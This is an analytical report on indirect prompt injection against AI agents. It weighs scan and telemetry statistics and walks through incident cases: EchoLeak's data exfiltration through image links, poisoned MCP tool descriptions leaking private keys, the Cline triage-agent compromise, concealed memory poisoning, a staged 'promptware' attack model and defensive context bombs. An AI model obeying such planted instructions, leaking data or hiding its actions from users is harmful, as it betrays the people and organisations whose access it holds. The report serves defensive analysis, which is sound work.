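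Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the text. On 2 December it said that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would no longer write such measures as prompts. Frequent calls don't fully explain the text, because the developer could trigger it with a single request. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

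A scan of web pages could not have found this injection, because it arrived as a tool result from a supplier the user was paying. A rule that trusts text from known companies would also have let it through. An action check would have been more likely to catch it, because sending a code repository's address to a cloud provider is unrelated to an ordinary query about a server.

### Whether attempts are increasing

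Google repeated its scan on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is the best public evidence of a rise, because Google searched the same archive again and people checked the results. Google expects further growth.

Google doesn't give the counts behind the 32% increase. A rise from 25 to 33 would be 32%, as would one from 25,000 to 33,000, but the smaller rise could easily be chance. Google also doesn't state whether it counted pages, sites or separate instructions. If it counted pages, a single owner could produce a big jump by adding one line to every page of a large site. A larger archive could also raise the count. If November's had 2.2 billion pages and February's 2.9 billion, the count would rise by 32% with no change in how common injections were. Google doesn't mention adjusting for this.

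The pages in the academic study can't show whether injections are becoming more common, because the sample includes only pages that still had one in October 2025 and omits those that had removed theirs. Of the older copies available, 66% of those from a year earlier and 93% of those from three months earlier already contained an injection. By January 2026, about a third of the injections that had been in ordinary page elements were gone, so the omitted pages could be numerous.

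Check Point reports a much steeper rise in its telemetry. Detections in long prompts increased about fivefold between March and May 2026, while the rate for short prompts stayed roughly the same. By May the detections were approaching 1% of everything the company observed. A prompt here is any text a customer's system sends to a model. Long prompts often include web pages, documents and tool results, so Check Point considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection.

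That is a reasonable inference, but Check Point measured the length of the text, not where the suspicious part came from. Its chart shows a monthly median rate without the totals behind it. The company also notes that customers' prompts grew longer as they adopted agents, and a longer text gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. If a detector reads text in chunks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 0.2% of harmless prompts with two chunks and 1.0% of those with ten, a fivefold rise with no attacks. The example is hypothetical, but the published figures don't rule out this effect.

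Check Point's marketing presents the finding without its qualifications. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) carries the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

The table shows what each source counted.

| Source | What it counted | Out of how many | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Malicious injections in Common Crawl | 2–3 billion pages a month | Up 32% in three months, no count |
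| Khodayari and colleagues | Pages with a confirmed injection | 1.2 billion pages | 9,676 |
| Unit 42 | Aims and techniques in its telemetry | Not given | Percentages and 12 described cases |
| Sewani | Selected cases | Not given | 10 |
| Zscaler | Sites in two scam campaigns | Not given | 11 |
| Check Point Research | Detections in long prompts | All text observed, amount not given | Nearly 1% in May, up fivefold since March |

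The one clear denominator, the academic study's 1.2 billion web addresses, applies to only 12,075 injections. The study's own abstract pairs it with about 15,300, and Check Point's report repeats that figure, but the total includes 3,312 injections that came from the other search engines.

The number of items that a scan or a detector flags is

N × (r·d + (1 − r)·f),

where N is the number of items it examines. As before, r is the share that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. A rise in any of the four can raise the count, and only r describes the web itself.

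N grows when a security company gains customers or when its customers' agents read more pages. A company that protects twice as many agents will record about twice as many injections, even if nobody plants a new one. Dividing the number of recorded injections by N removes this effect, so the missing denominators matter.

Better detectors raise d. If Unit 42 updated its software to recognise one more of the 22 techniques, it would start to find existing injections that it had missed.

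Copied educational text raises f unless people review the matches. In the Common Crawl part of the academic study, more than half of the 27,860 matching phrases were false alarms. If the number of articles explaining prompt injection had doubled, an unreviewed count would have risen by 57% with no new injections. Some text is also hard to classify. Unit 42's own article opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a scan could reasonably count this because it is an instruction to AI agents on a web page.

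More agents may also increase r without any increase in crime, because site owners who dislike automated visitors respond by planting instructions against them.

All four security companies sell protection against the threat they measure. Unit 42's article lists the relevant products near the top, and Sewani's ends by assuring readers that Forcepoint's customers are safe. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) presented its findings to executives under the heading "AI Agents Are Getting Phished". Google sells agents as well as security, so it gains from showing that the threat is real and that Google has it under control. These interests don't make the individual cases false, and Unit 42 and Zscaler also published details that weaken the sales pitch, such as the fact that no attack on ad review was confirmed to have succeeded. But commercial interest does affect which cases a company publishes,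 so a collection of striking examples is poor evidence of what is typical.

### From an attempt to a successful attack

An instruction planted in a web page has no effect until an agent fetches the page. The text then has to remain after software prepares the page for the model, the model has to follow the instruction, and the agent needs a tool that can carry it out. A guard layer or a request for the user's approval may still stop the action.

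Many attempts probably fail at the retrieval step. Chang, Bao and colleagues note in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that systems rarely retrieve ordinary planted text in response to natural questions. They also show that attackers can get around this by adding a separate piece of text solely to get the page retrieved. The scammers that Zscaler found were already trying a simpler method with their search terms.

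Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. For closed commercial models it was 0.6% across all formats. Some of the injections that worked had trivial effects, such as a reply in German. The models had no tools, so the test does not show how often these injections cause harm.

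Zscaler gave its test agent a way to pay and ran it on 26 models in a closed environment, with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid for the fake licence: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The imitation DeBank site fooled two models under some conditions, but none when the agent could also compare it with the official site. Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". They show that the pages could work on some agents, but all of these were Zscaler's own test agents.

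The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but nobody has shown that an agent sent any of them. SC Media reports that none was for the small sum the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that the wallet had been used in earlier scams. People could also have paid, because the page shows human visitors the same offer.

Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". Anyone using that database to count successful attacks would therefore include one that Zscaler did not report.

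As a rough estimate from the academic figures, an agent that reads 1,000 random Common Crawl pages a day would encounter a planted instruction about once every 125 days, assuming 8 such pages per million. If it obeyed 1.6% of them, it would do so about once in 22 years, and most likely it would only output nonsense text. A million such agents would together encounter 8,000 planted instructions a day and obey about 125.

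These numbers suggest why a single company may run agents for years without noticing an attack, while a provider that serves a million agents sees attempts every day. The provider therefore has much more reason to pay for a guard layer, and much better data for building one. The numbers aren't a forecast, because real agents don't choose pages at random and a scammer can target the searches most likely to lead to a payment.

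## What incident and vulnerability records show

Web scans can find planted instructions, but they seldom reveal whether one has worked on a real victim. Incident databases and vulnerability records should be better evidence of that. They contain cases of three grades, which are easy to confuse:

- a demonstrated flaw, where researchers made an attack work and nobody knows of any abuse
- a field attempt, where someone tried an attack outside a test but no victim has come to light
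- confirmed harm, where a victim lost something or had a system altered

Most of the famous cases are demonstrated flaws, but the payment scams that Zscaler found and the promotional "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft (2026) investigated were real-world attempts at prompt injection.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak those files by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

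1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions checks the message and lets it through, because the text reads like an ordinary business request to a colleague.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. An output filter is supposed to remove outside links, but it doesn't recognise this way of writing them.
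4. The employee's software tries to load the image without waiting for a click. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites, but this address goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows.
5. The Teams service requests the address, which delivers the details to the attacker's server.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, announced it in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak was therefore a flaw in a real product, but the only known attackers were the researchers who demonstrated it. Reddy and Gujral call it "real-world" in their title and describe it as "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration", but they also write that the early fix prevented harm.

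A better detector might have caught this email, but an attacker could have reworded it. Limits on Copilot would have been more reliable. The email's wording wouldn't have mattered if Copilot hadn't combined strangers' emails with internal files, or if the software had refused to load outside images by any route. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, and that this makes Copilot somewhat less useful, since those messages may contain relevant information.

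### A poisoned tool description

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an injection planted in a tool's description. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) calls this tool poisoning and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the coding tool Cursor among the affected providers.

In the main demonstration, a user connected Cursor to an outside MCP server with a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the agent to open files containing private keys and send their contents along with the numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent the keys with the numbers.

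The guard layer here was an approval prompt that Cursor showed the user before running the tool. The prompt displayed a shortened version of the call that didn't show the keys, so even a careful user had little chance of noticing. There were no reported victims.

No single patch could fix this, because many companies make software that loads MCP tools. Invariant Labs advised them to show users the full tool descriptions and to lock each tool to the version the user had approved, since a supplier could otherwise add the instructions after approval. A detector could have caught the planted text, but only if it checked tool descriptions as well as tool results. Narrower permissions would have worked regardless of the wording, because an agent can't send key files it can't open.

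### Four reports in July 2026

*AI agent security*, an article in The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), describes four pieces of research from about ten days in July as four teams breaking agents in four ways. None of the four documents a victim, and only one clearly involves prompt injection.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine preset tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail and calendar. A click on Anthropic's website can start them. Manifold Security found that the assistant didn't check whether a person had clicked, so any other browser extension able to run a script on that site could forge the click.

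By default, the user still had to approve the task before the assistant read any mail, but users who had switched on "Act without asking" lost that protection. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 with approval on and 9.6 with it off. Anthropic had narrowed the permissions in May, after an earlier flaw let extensions send the assistant any text. That limited the damage, but The Hacker News (2026) examined Anthropic's 7 July release and found the flaw still there, with no fix by 14 July.

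Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't write any instructions. The agent receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote, so a detector would have nothing to find. Manifold's proposed fix is one line of ordinary code that rejects forged clicks.

The second report concerns poisoned memory. The attack is probably the one in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write a single email that makes an agent save a false memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, didn't reveal this to the user, and acted on the memory in a later session. On 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests used invented users on isolated mail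 servers and assumed that the email had got past any spam filter.

Guard layers did badly. The detector DataSentinel missed 92% of the emails. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of what an agent did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agent. Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done worked much better, reducing the attack's success rate on OpenClaw to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false memory 68% of the time, so the user would have to read the report and delete the false memory. Requiring the user's consent before the agent saves anything it learned from a stranger's email would address the problem earlier.

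The third report is about poisoned model weights. The attacker tampers with the model itself, so the text that reaches the agent can be harmless. A text detector would therefore be of little use, but a company can protect itself by checking where a model came from before installing it.

The fourth, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, is a six-week survey of the connectors that link these assistants to other companies' services. One change every nine minutes comes to about 6,700 over the six weeks, and some of them gave a connector new tools or the power to alter data. This matters for any defence that relies on narrow permissions, because a connector that could only read files when a company approved it may later be able to change them. The four items from July are therefore one prompt injection, two other kinds of flaw and a survey, so counting them as four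 attacks would be wrong.

### Cline, from flaw to harm

Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their computers. On 21 December 2025, the company set up a separate Claude-based agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an instruction in the title of such a report could let an attacker steal the company's publishing credentials. The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the program that built new releases each night, and that program could use the credentials. An attacker who got the agent to run commands could plant files in the shared storage and take the credentials once the nightly program loaded them.

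The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and got no response. On 28 January someone else used an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation to file a report containing an injection, then closed the report and retitled it "user error". The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, which draws on GitHub's public records, lists several more test reports from the same account over the next three days.

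Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within about 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry from which developers install many software packages. On 17 February someone used the still-active credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline withdrew it about eight hours later. In under seven weeks, the case went from a demonstrated flaw to a field attempt and then to confirmed harm.

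The harm was mild. Users got a program they hadn't asked for, but it was legitimate, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken their data. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer computers may have been affected than the title suggests, since automated systems also download packages and some people download the same one twice.

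The link between the injection and the stolen credential is also an inference. Cline describes what an attacker could have done but has not published a record of the theft, and Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project. The security company Socket calls the method "suspected" in a report collected by the AI Incident Database. Still, someone was trying injections on the vulnerable agent three weeks before the credential turned up in an outsider's possession, and no other explanation fits as well.

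Cline doesn't mention any detector or action check on the sorting agent. The agent's main protection was limited permissions on GitHub, which failed because the power to run commands gave it indirect access to much more. A detector might have stopped the injection of 28 January, but the attacker could have kept filing reports until one got through. Without the power to run commands, the agent couldn't have planted the files, whatever instructions the report contained. Cline's listed fixes also reduce access and don't include a detector. It removed the sorting agent, limited future ones to read-only access, stopped sharing storage with programs that handle credentials, and replaced long-lived credentials with ones that expire.

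### What the records admit

Researchers usually look for cases like these in five public sources, which serve different purposes. None of them publishes a count of prompt injections by grade.

| Source | What it admits | How it codes prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws | Flaws in particular products, usually with the maker's agreement | By the type of weakness, which may be a very general one |
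| AI Incident Database | Events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Mostly in the text of the reports, with formal categories for only some entries |
| OECD's incident monitor | News stories, which software sorts into incidents and hazards | Under broad headings such as digital security |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Techniques, illustrated by selected case studies | As a technique with direct and indirect forms |
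| Lists from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security | Kinds of risk, in an order that experts choose | As the top risk for language model applications in 2025 |

The CVE entry for EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, shows that prompt injection fits awkwardly into a system designed for ordinary software. The entry, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists the flaw under CWE-74, a broad category that also covers SQL injection. A narrower category for prompt injection, CWE-1427, already existed, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss EchoLeak, the best-known case.

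The entry also leaves the severity of the flaw unsettled. Microsoft scored it 9.3, or critical, while analysts at the US government's vulnerability database scored it 7.5, or high. Microsoft judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, and the government's analysts judged that it could do neither. Whether a count of critical prompt injections includes EchoLeak therefore depends on which score is used.

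The entry's exploitation field reads "none". US officials filled it in on 14 June 2025, three days after publication, so it is good evidence of what they knew then but weaker evidence about anything that came to light later. The entry's automated forecast is even less useful. In November 2026, it gave EchoLeak a 7% chance of exploitation in the next month, higher than for 94% of flaws. But Microsoft had fixed Copilot for every customer 18 months earlier, and nobody can run an old version because the service exists only on Microsoft's servers.

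Many flaws in agents never get a CVE entry. The Hacker News found neither a CVE entry nor a public advisory from Anthropic for the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report as a duplicate because an earlier one already covered the underlying problem. This is ordinary practice, but it means that CVE counts partly depend on how companies organise their reports.

The OECD's monitor, by contrast, admits cases readily and sometimes classes them as more serious than they are. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at Zenity Labs developed using malicious calendar invitations. The monitor classes it as an incident involving direct harm. Its AI-generated explanation gives the demonstration of the exploit as the reason, a standard that would count every successful test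 as harm.

OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) goes further, stating that data thefts occurred before OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. The entry doesn't identify a victim, and the security company Radware had found the flaw through its own research. The title of Radware's *ZombieAgent* refers to flaws that "let data theft continue", which software could easily mistake for news of actual thefts. The monitor made a similar error with Zscaler's payment scams. All three entries overstate the harm, but three are too few to estimate an error rate.

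News coverage makes it harder to separate laboratory tests from attacks on real users. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, warns about AGENTS.md, a file that holds a software project's instructions for coding agents. The title could describe either a test or an attack. Malicious instructions in such a file are also hard to detect, because the file's purpose is to tell agents what to do.

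The AI Incident Database, which people edit, groups all reports on one event under a single entry, so heavy press coverage doesn't inflate the count. The Cline case is entry 1680, which gives a rough idea of the database's size, but the entries cover every kind of AI harm, from car crashes to fake videos. To count prompt injections, a researcher would have to read the likely entries and grade each one. The resulting count would still combine actual harm with near misses, because the database includes both.

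MITRE ATLAS comes closest to separating the grades of evidence, because it labels its case studies as either incidents or exercises. But its editors choose cases to illustrate techniques, so they may include only one example of a technique with ten known victims. The number of case studies is therefore a better guide to the variety of attacks than to their frequency.

OWASP's lists can't show a trend. Prompt injection already ranks first in the list for language model applications, so it can't rise further. The categories also overlap. Reddy and Gujral assign the steps of EchoLeak to five of the ten risks in an earlier version of that list, so a tally of cases by category would count the same attack five times. A newer OWASP list for agents uses different categories, with separate entries for hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory.

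### Why the counts mislead

Researchers look for new attacks because old ones usually don't earn attention, even when they still work. As a result, the records contain many unusual chains of flaws like EchoLeak and few repetitions of simple tricks, although criminals tend to prefer simple methods that work. The mix of published cases could therefore change even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

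Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Cline's account is unusually frank, but the company wrote it only after Khan had published the flaw and a stranger had published the altered package. Zenity's attacks on Claude in Chrome and on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, took much longer to become public. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, Zenity told the companies in late 2025 and early 2026, and published in August 2026 with the flaws still unpatched. A chart by publication date would therefore show a rise in August from attacks reported months earlier.

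A change in disclosure policy can also create a trend in the records. In 2024 Microsoft began issuing CVE entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install. Without that decision, EchoLeak might not have an entry. Other companies may still keep similar flaws private.

Victims may not know they were attacked. EchoLeak's email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the memory attack counted as a success only if the agent did not reveal it. A victim who later discovers a leak may blame a stolen password, because the agent used its normal permissions and logged normal actions. Cline's case came to light partly because the altered package was publicly available. If the attacker had used the same access to copy one company's private files, the attack might not appear in any incident or vulnerability record.

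The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that a harm is rare when victims would notice it. People check their bank statements and complain when money is missing. If agents were making fraudulent payments on a large scale, someone would probably have traced one to an injection by now, though a few small payments could easily escape notice. People get no similar record of which documents an assistant has read or which false memories it has saved, so the near absence of confirmed data thefts is much weaker evidence that they are rare.

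Case counts also don't reflect how many users each case could affect. By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot, and EchoLeak could have affected any of them. The poisoned tool would have affected only the people who installed it, but the two count as one case each. A fall from 20 flaws to ten would still leave more people exposed if the ten were in products with a hundred times as many users.

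### What a useful count would need

Suppose 1,000 injections a year cause harm, victims recognise 1% of them, and half of those victims report what happened. The records will contain five cases. If better logging raises the share that victims recognise to 3%, the records will contain 15, even though the number of harmful injections hasn't changed. With numbers this small, chance alone could also double or halve the count from one year to the next.

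To support a forecast, a count would therefore need a fixed definition of prompt injection that settles cases like the forged clicks in advance. It would also need separate totals for demonstrated flaws, field attempts and confirmed harm. Editors would need to revisit old entries, since Cline's case changed grade twice. Each entry should give the dates of the attack and of publication, and the number of people affected.

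Like the telemetry figures, it would need a denominator. For confirmed harm, the best denominator would be the number of tasks that agents carry out with access to outside text, which model providers could estimate but don't publish. For flaws, it could be the total number that companies report. GCVE's scorecard for Microsoft covers 4,921 CVE records in 180 days, so the company could issue several more prompt injection entries in a year just because it was finding more flaws of every kind.

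Until someone keeps such a count, individual cases are more useful than totals. The Cline case is the best documented here, and it shows that an injection can plausibly lead from a public web form to thousands of downloads of altered software. We can't tell from it how many similar attacks have gone unrecorded.

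## How attacks are expected to change

Records of real attacks are too sparse to project a trend, so forecasts are based mostly on what attackers stand to gain and what researchers have shown to be possible.

### More attempts

Google expects attempted injections to grow in number and sophistication in the near future because attacks are becoming more rewarding and easier to carry out. Injection used to be exotic and difficult, and a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's request reliably. Agents are now more capable, so taking one over is worth more to an attacker. Attackers have also begun to automate their work with agents, which reduces the effort each attack takes.

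On average, an attempt pays if

p·V > C,

where p is the chance that it works, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of trying. Google expects V to rise and C to fall. Its forecast depends less on p, which has fallen for many newer models when the attacks stay the same.

Suppose a prompt injection attempt costs one cent and a success is worth $50. If 1% of attempts work, the attacker makes an average of 49 cents per attempt. If better models cut that rate to 0.01%, the attacker loses an average of half a cent per attempt. But if automation then cuts the cost to a tenth of a cent, the attacker profits again. So if costs fall quickly enough, more robust models may not reduce the number of attempts.

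Some evidence suggests that attackers' costs are falling. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen keys to AI services, so someone else pays for the computing. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that attackers built to take over exposed AI models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Both cases concern AI as a hacking tool, however, and cheaper hacking may not lead to more prompt injection. Google's two scans and the scam pages that Zscaler found provide more direct evidence. Google's scans showed a rise, though its absolute size is unknown, and the scam pages at least show a financial motive.

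A fair test of Google's argument would be to repeat the scan for several years and measure the share of searched websites, rather than pages, that contain malicious injections. If that share stayed flat while the use of agents grew several-fold, the argument would look wrong.

### From open commands to plausible requests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to move from obvious commands to forged approvals and other false context. This shift would be a kind of selection, because developers train models and detectors on known attacks, so obvious commands stop working first. Attackers who track their results are left with texts that look like part of the user's task. They also have a reason to hide the effect, since a user who notices a wrong payment may reverse it and report the text that caused it.

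Jailbreaks have already gone through a similar change. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes how early ones simply told the model to ignore its instructions. Later ones used invented characters, unusual text formats, or long conversations that gradually shifted the model's behaviour. Some injections now also delay their effect by leaving the agent with an instruction that applies only when the user later types a common phrase. This gets around defences that restrict the agent only while it handles untrusted text.

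Laboratory experiments strongly support this projection, since adaptive attackers repeatedly settled on disguised requests and often hid the result from the user. There is no evidence from real attacks, partly because the web scans would have missed most such requests.

A model provider could test this projection by collecting several hundred confirmed hijackings of current agents, selected by what the agent did rather than by how the attack was worded. If most of them began with an overt command, the projection would be wrong about which attacks work.

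### The promptware model

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, argue that prompt injection has become the first step of something closer to malware. They call it promptware and divide it into seven stages:

1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters the model's context, for instance through a web page or a calendar invitation.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model past its safety training or its developer's rules, as in a jailbreak. An attack can skip this stage if it asks for something the agent would do anyway.
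3. **Reconnaissance.** The injected text has the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach. In conventional hacking, the attacker does this before breaking in.
4. **Persistence.** The instructions survive beyond one session, either in a document or message that the agent may retrieve again, or in the agent's own long-term memory.
5. **Command and control.** The agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker can change its goal later. This requires persistence.
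6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective.** The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as leaking data, sending money or running malicious code. Its permissions limit the damage.

A 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT shows how the stages fit together. A researcher used a web page to plant instructions in the assistant's memory. The instructions told it to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands, which the researcher could change at will.

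Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In their abstract, they report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages. In their introduction, they report at least 15, which matches the figure for 2025–2026 alone. Their detailed table, which is the source of the averages below, adds up to 22. None of the attacks had more than five stages.

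| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 4.0 |

Most of the steady increase that Brodt and colleagues see in the share of attacks with four or more stages comes from the difference between three cases in 2023 and all later cases. The share rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, which could easily be chance with so few cases.

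Choosing prominent cases could also produce an increase in the number of stages, because a researcher who demonstrates a new stage gets more attention than one who repeats a simple trick. Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers, so they are weak evidence of what criminals do. In the main exception, from November 2024, someone persuaded an agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, but that person was talking to the agent directly and the attack had only three stages.

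Some stages are also easy to reach. Brodt and colleagues count an email waiting in an inbox as persistence, because the assistant may retrieve it again, so they credit EchoLeak with four stages for a single email. If waiting in an inbox or a shared document didn't count, five of the 22 longer attacks would drop to three stages. Greshake and colleagues had already described worm-like spread between email assistants in 2023, but the table lists their work without lateral movement.

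The cases therefore show that longer chains are possible in more products, not that attackers are using them. An assistant with no memory or tools gives an attack little to persist in or spread through. The model also helps defenders find places to stop an attack after the initial injection, which is how its designers recommend using it. They call it "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

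### Persistence

Persistence makes a successful injection more valuable to an attacker. An injection that enters an agent's memory could affect a hundred later sessions, so the attack can be worthwhile even with a much lower initial success rate. Brodt and colleagues consider memory the stronger form of persistence because its contents enter every later conversation, even unrelated ones.

This stronger form hasn't clearly become more common in their cases. It appears in two of the 12 from 2024 and four of the 21 from the last period. Three of those four targeted coding tools (Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf). The memory attack in the July reports that Constantin collected worked well in tests, but again had no known victim.

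Configuration files and skills may be easier targets than memory. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a particular job. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so a malicious skill doesn't need to disguise a command as data. In one of the January 2026 cases, a skill file made Claude Cowork leak a user's documents. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in open-source repositories. This is the best sign of criminal interest in this route, although a malicious toolset can also contain ordinary malware that doesn't depend on fooling a model.

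Providers could test the projection by auditing stored memories and installed skills across many users. Finding almost no entries written by attackers would be strong evidence against it, because persistent instructions have to be stored somewhere.

### Spread between agents

A worm needs an agent that reads messages from outside and can send messages to other agents. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated one called Morris II, which made email assistants copy its text into outgoing mail. In December 2025, another demonstration worm, AgentHopper, spread between coding agents through shared code repositories. Brodt and colleagues argue that worms change the economics of prompt injection, since one successful injection can compromise many systems.

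Whether a worm takes off depends on two numbers. If each compromised agent sends the text to k other agents, and each of those obeys it and passes it on with probability q, the average number of new infections per compromised agent is

R = k·q.

With 50 contacts and a q of 4%, R is 2 and the number of new infections doubles every round until the worm runs out of new targets. With a q of 1%, R is 0.5, and an outbreak reaches only about two agents on average before it dies out. Modest improvements in models or guard layers could therefore stop a worm completely, although they would only reduce the number of successful single attacks. A worm also has to reproduce its instructions, which gives a guard layer an additional signal to detect. Brodt and colleagues list a defence that compares what an assistant sends with what it has received, but warn that it would need frequent updates.

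Attack texts that work on the strongest models usually work on weaker ones too, so a worm that could infect the best assistants might spread among assistants that run on different models. So far, all three worms in the 36 cases are demonstrations. The projection will look steadily weaker if several years pass without an outbreak outside a laboratory while most office assistants can read and answer mail unsupervised.

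### Criminal tools and services

Most criminals don't write their own malware, and they may not write their own injections either. One skilled person could find a text that works and sell it to hundreds of others. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools for this purpose, but that doesn't mean they are selling the tools or using them successfully.

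Reports of a wider criminal market are easier to find. In June, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* how Cynthia Kaiser, of the security company Halcyon, described the dark-web trade in AI tools. In August the Russian site SecurityLab published Antipov (2026), *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, whose title refers to an $8 subscription and an uncensored model. These tools help people attack ordinary computers. Their sale shows that criminals will pay for AI services by subscription, which makes a market in injection kits plausible but isn't evidence that one exists. Bitsight's finding that chatter about AI agents rose by 67% isn't clear evidence either, because criminals may be discussing how to use agents rather than how to hijack them.

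Injection kits may also be a worse product than other malware, because a model developer can buy the kit too, train against its texts and protect every customer within days. Sellers would then have to keep finding new attacks, perhaps with automated attackers like those that OpenAI and Google have built. If such a market develops, security companies should see the same unfamiliar text used against many unrelated victims at about the same time. If they don't see this over the next year or two, that would suggest that the August report described experiments.

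### Injection as a defence

Companies can also use prompt injection against attackers. A criminal's agent that has broken into a network reads whatever it finds, so the network's owner can plant prompt injections there.

Malware authors were the first to plant text to influence the other side's AI. In 2025, Check Point described malware that carried a message assuring AI tools that the malware was harmless. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes how defenders can use planted text against attackers' AI agents. Tracebit sells canaries, decoy resources that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. In July 2026, it tested decoys containing a short text on a subject that AI models refuse to discuss. When an agent read the text, the safety system of the model or its provider often stopped the agent. Text about dangerous biology worked on the leading Western models, and text about sensitive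 Chinese politics worked on Chinese ones.

Each agent started with limited access to an Amazon cloud account that had about 300 resources and ten deliberately planted attack routes. Across 152 runs with five models, agents gained full administrator access in 57% of the runs without a context bomb and 5% of the runs with one. The runs without a context bomb also had no decoy, so the test can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy.

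Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, pointed out that defensive prompt injection works only on models with safety restrictions, and expected more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, from September, describes a new text that doesn't depend on a refusal. The text stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and a version with its refusals removed. In 82 attacks, the altered versions gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs and the original in 20.5%, which would fit one run in 43 and eight in 39. Removing the refusals seems to have made this small model worse at hacking, though larger models may not lose as much ability.

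By October, Tracebit had broadened the method. *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* covers nine techniques and seven models. Most of the techniques waste the agent's time or mislead it instead of triggering a refusal. One is a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys, and another is a set of encrypted files that take effort to crack. In one run, an agent based on GLM went through 825 pages from a fake service that kept returning the same six fragments.

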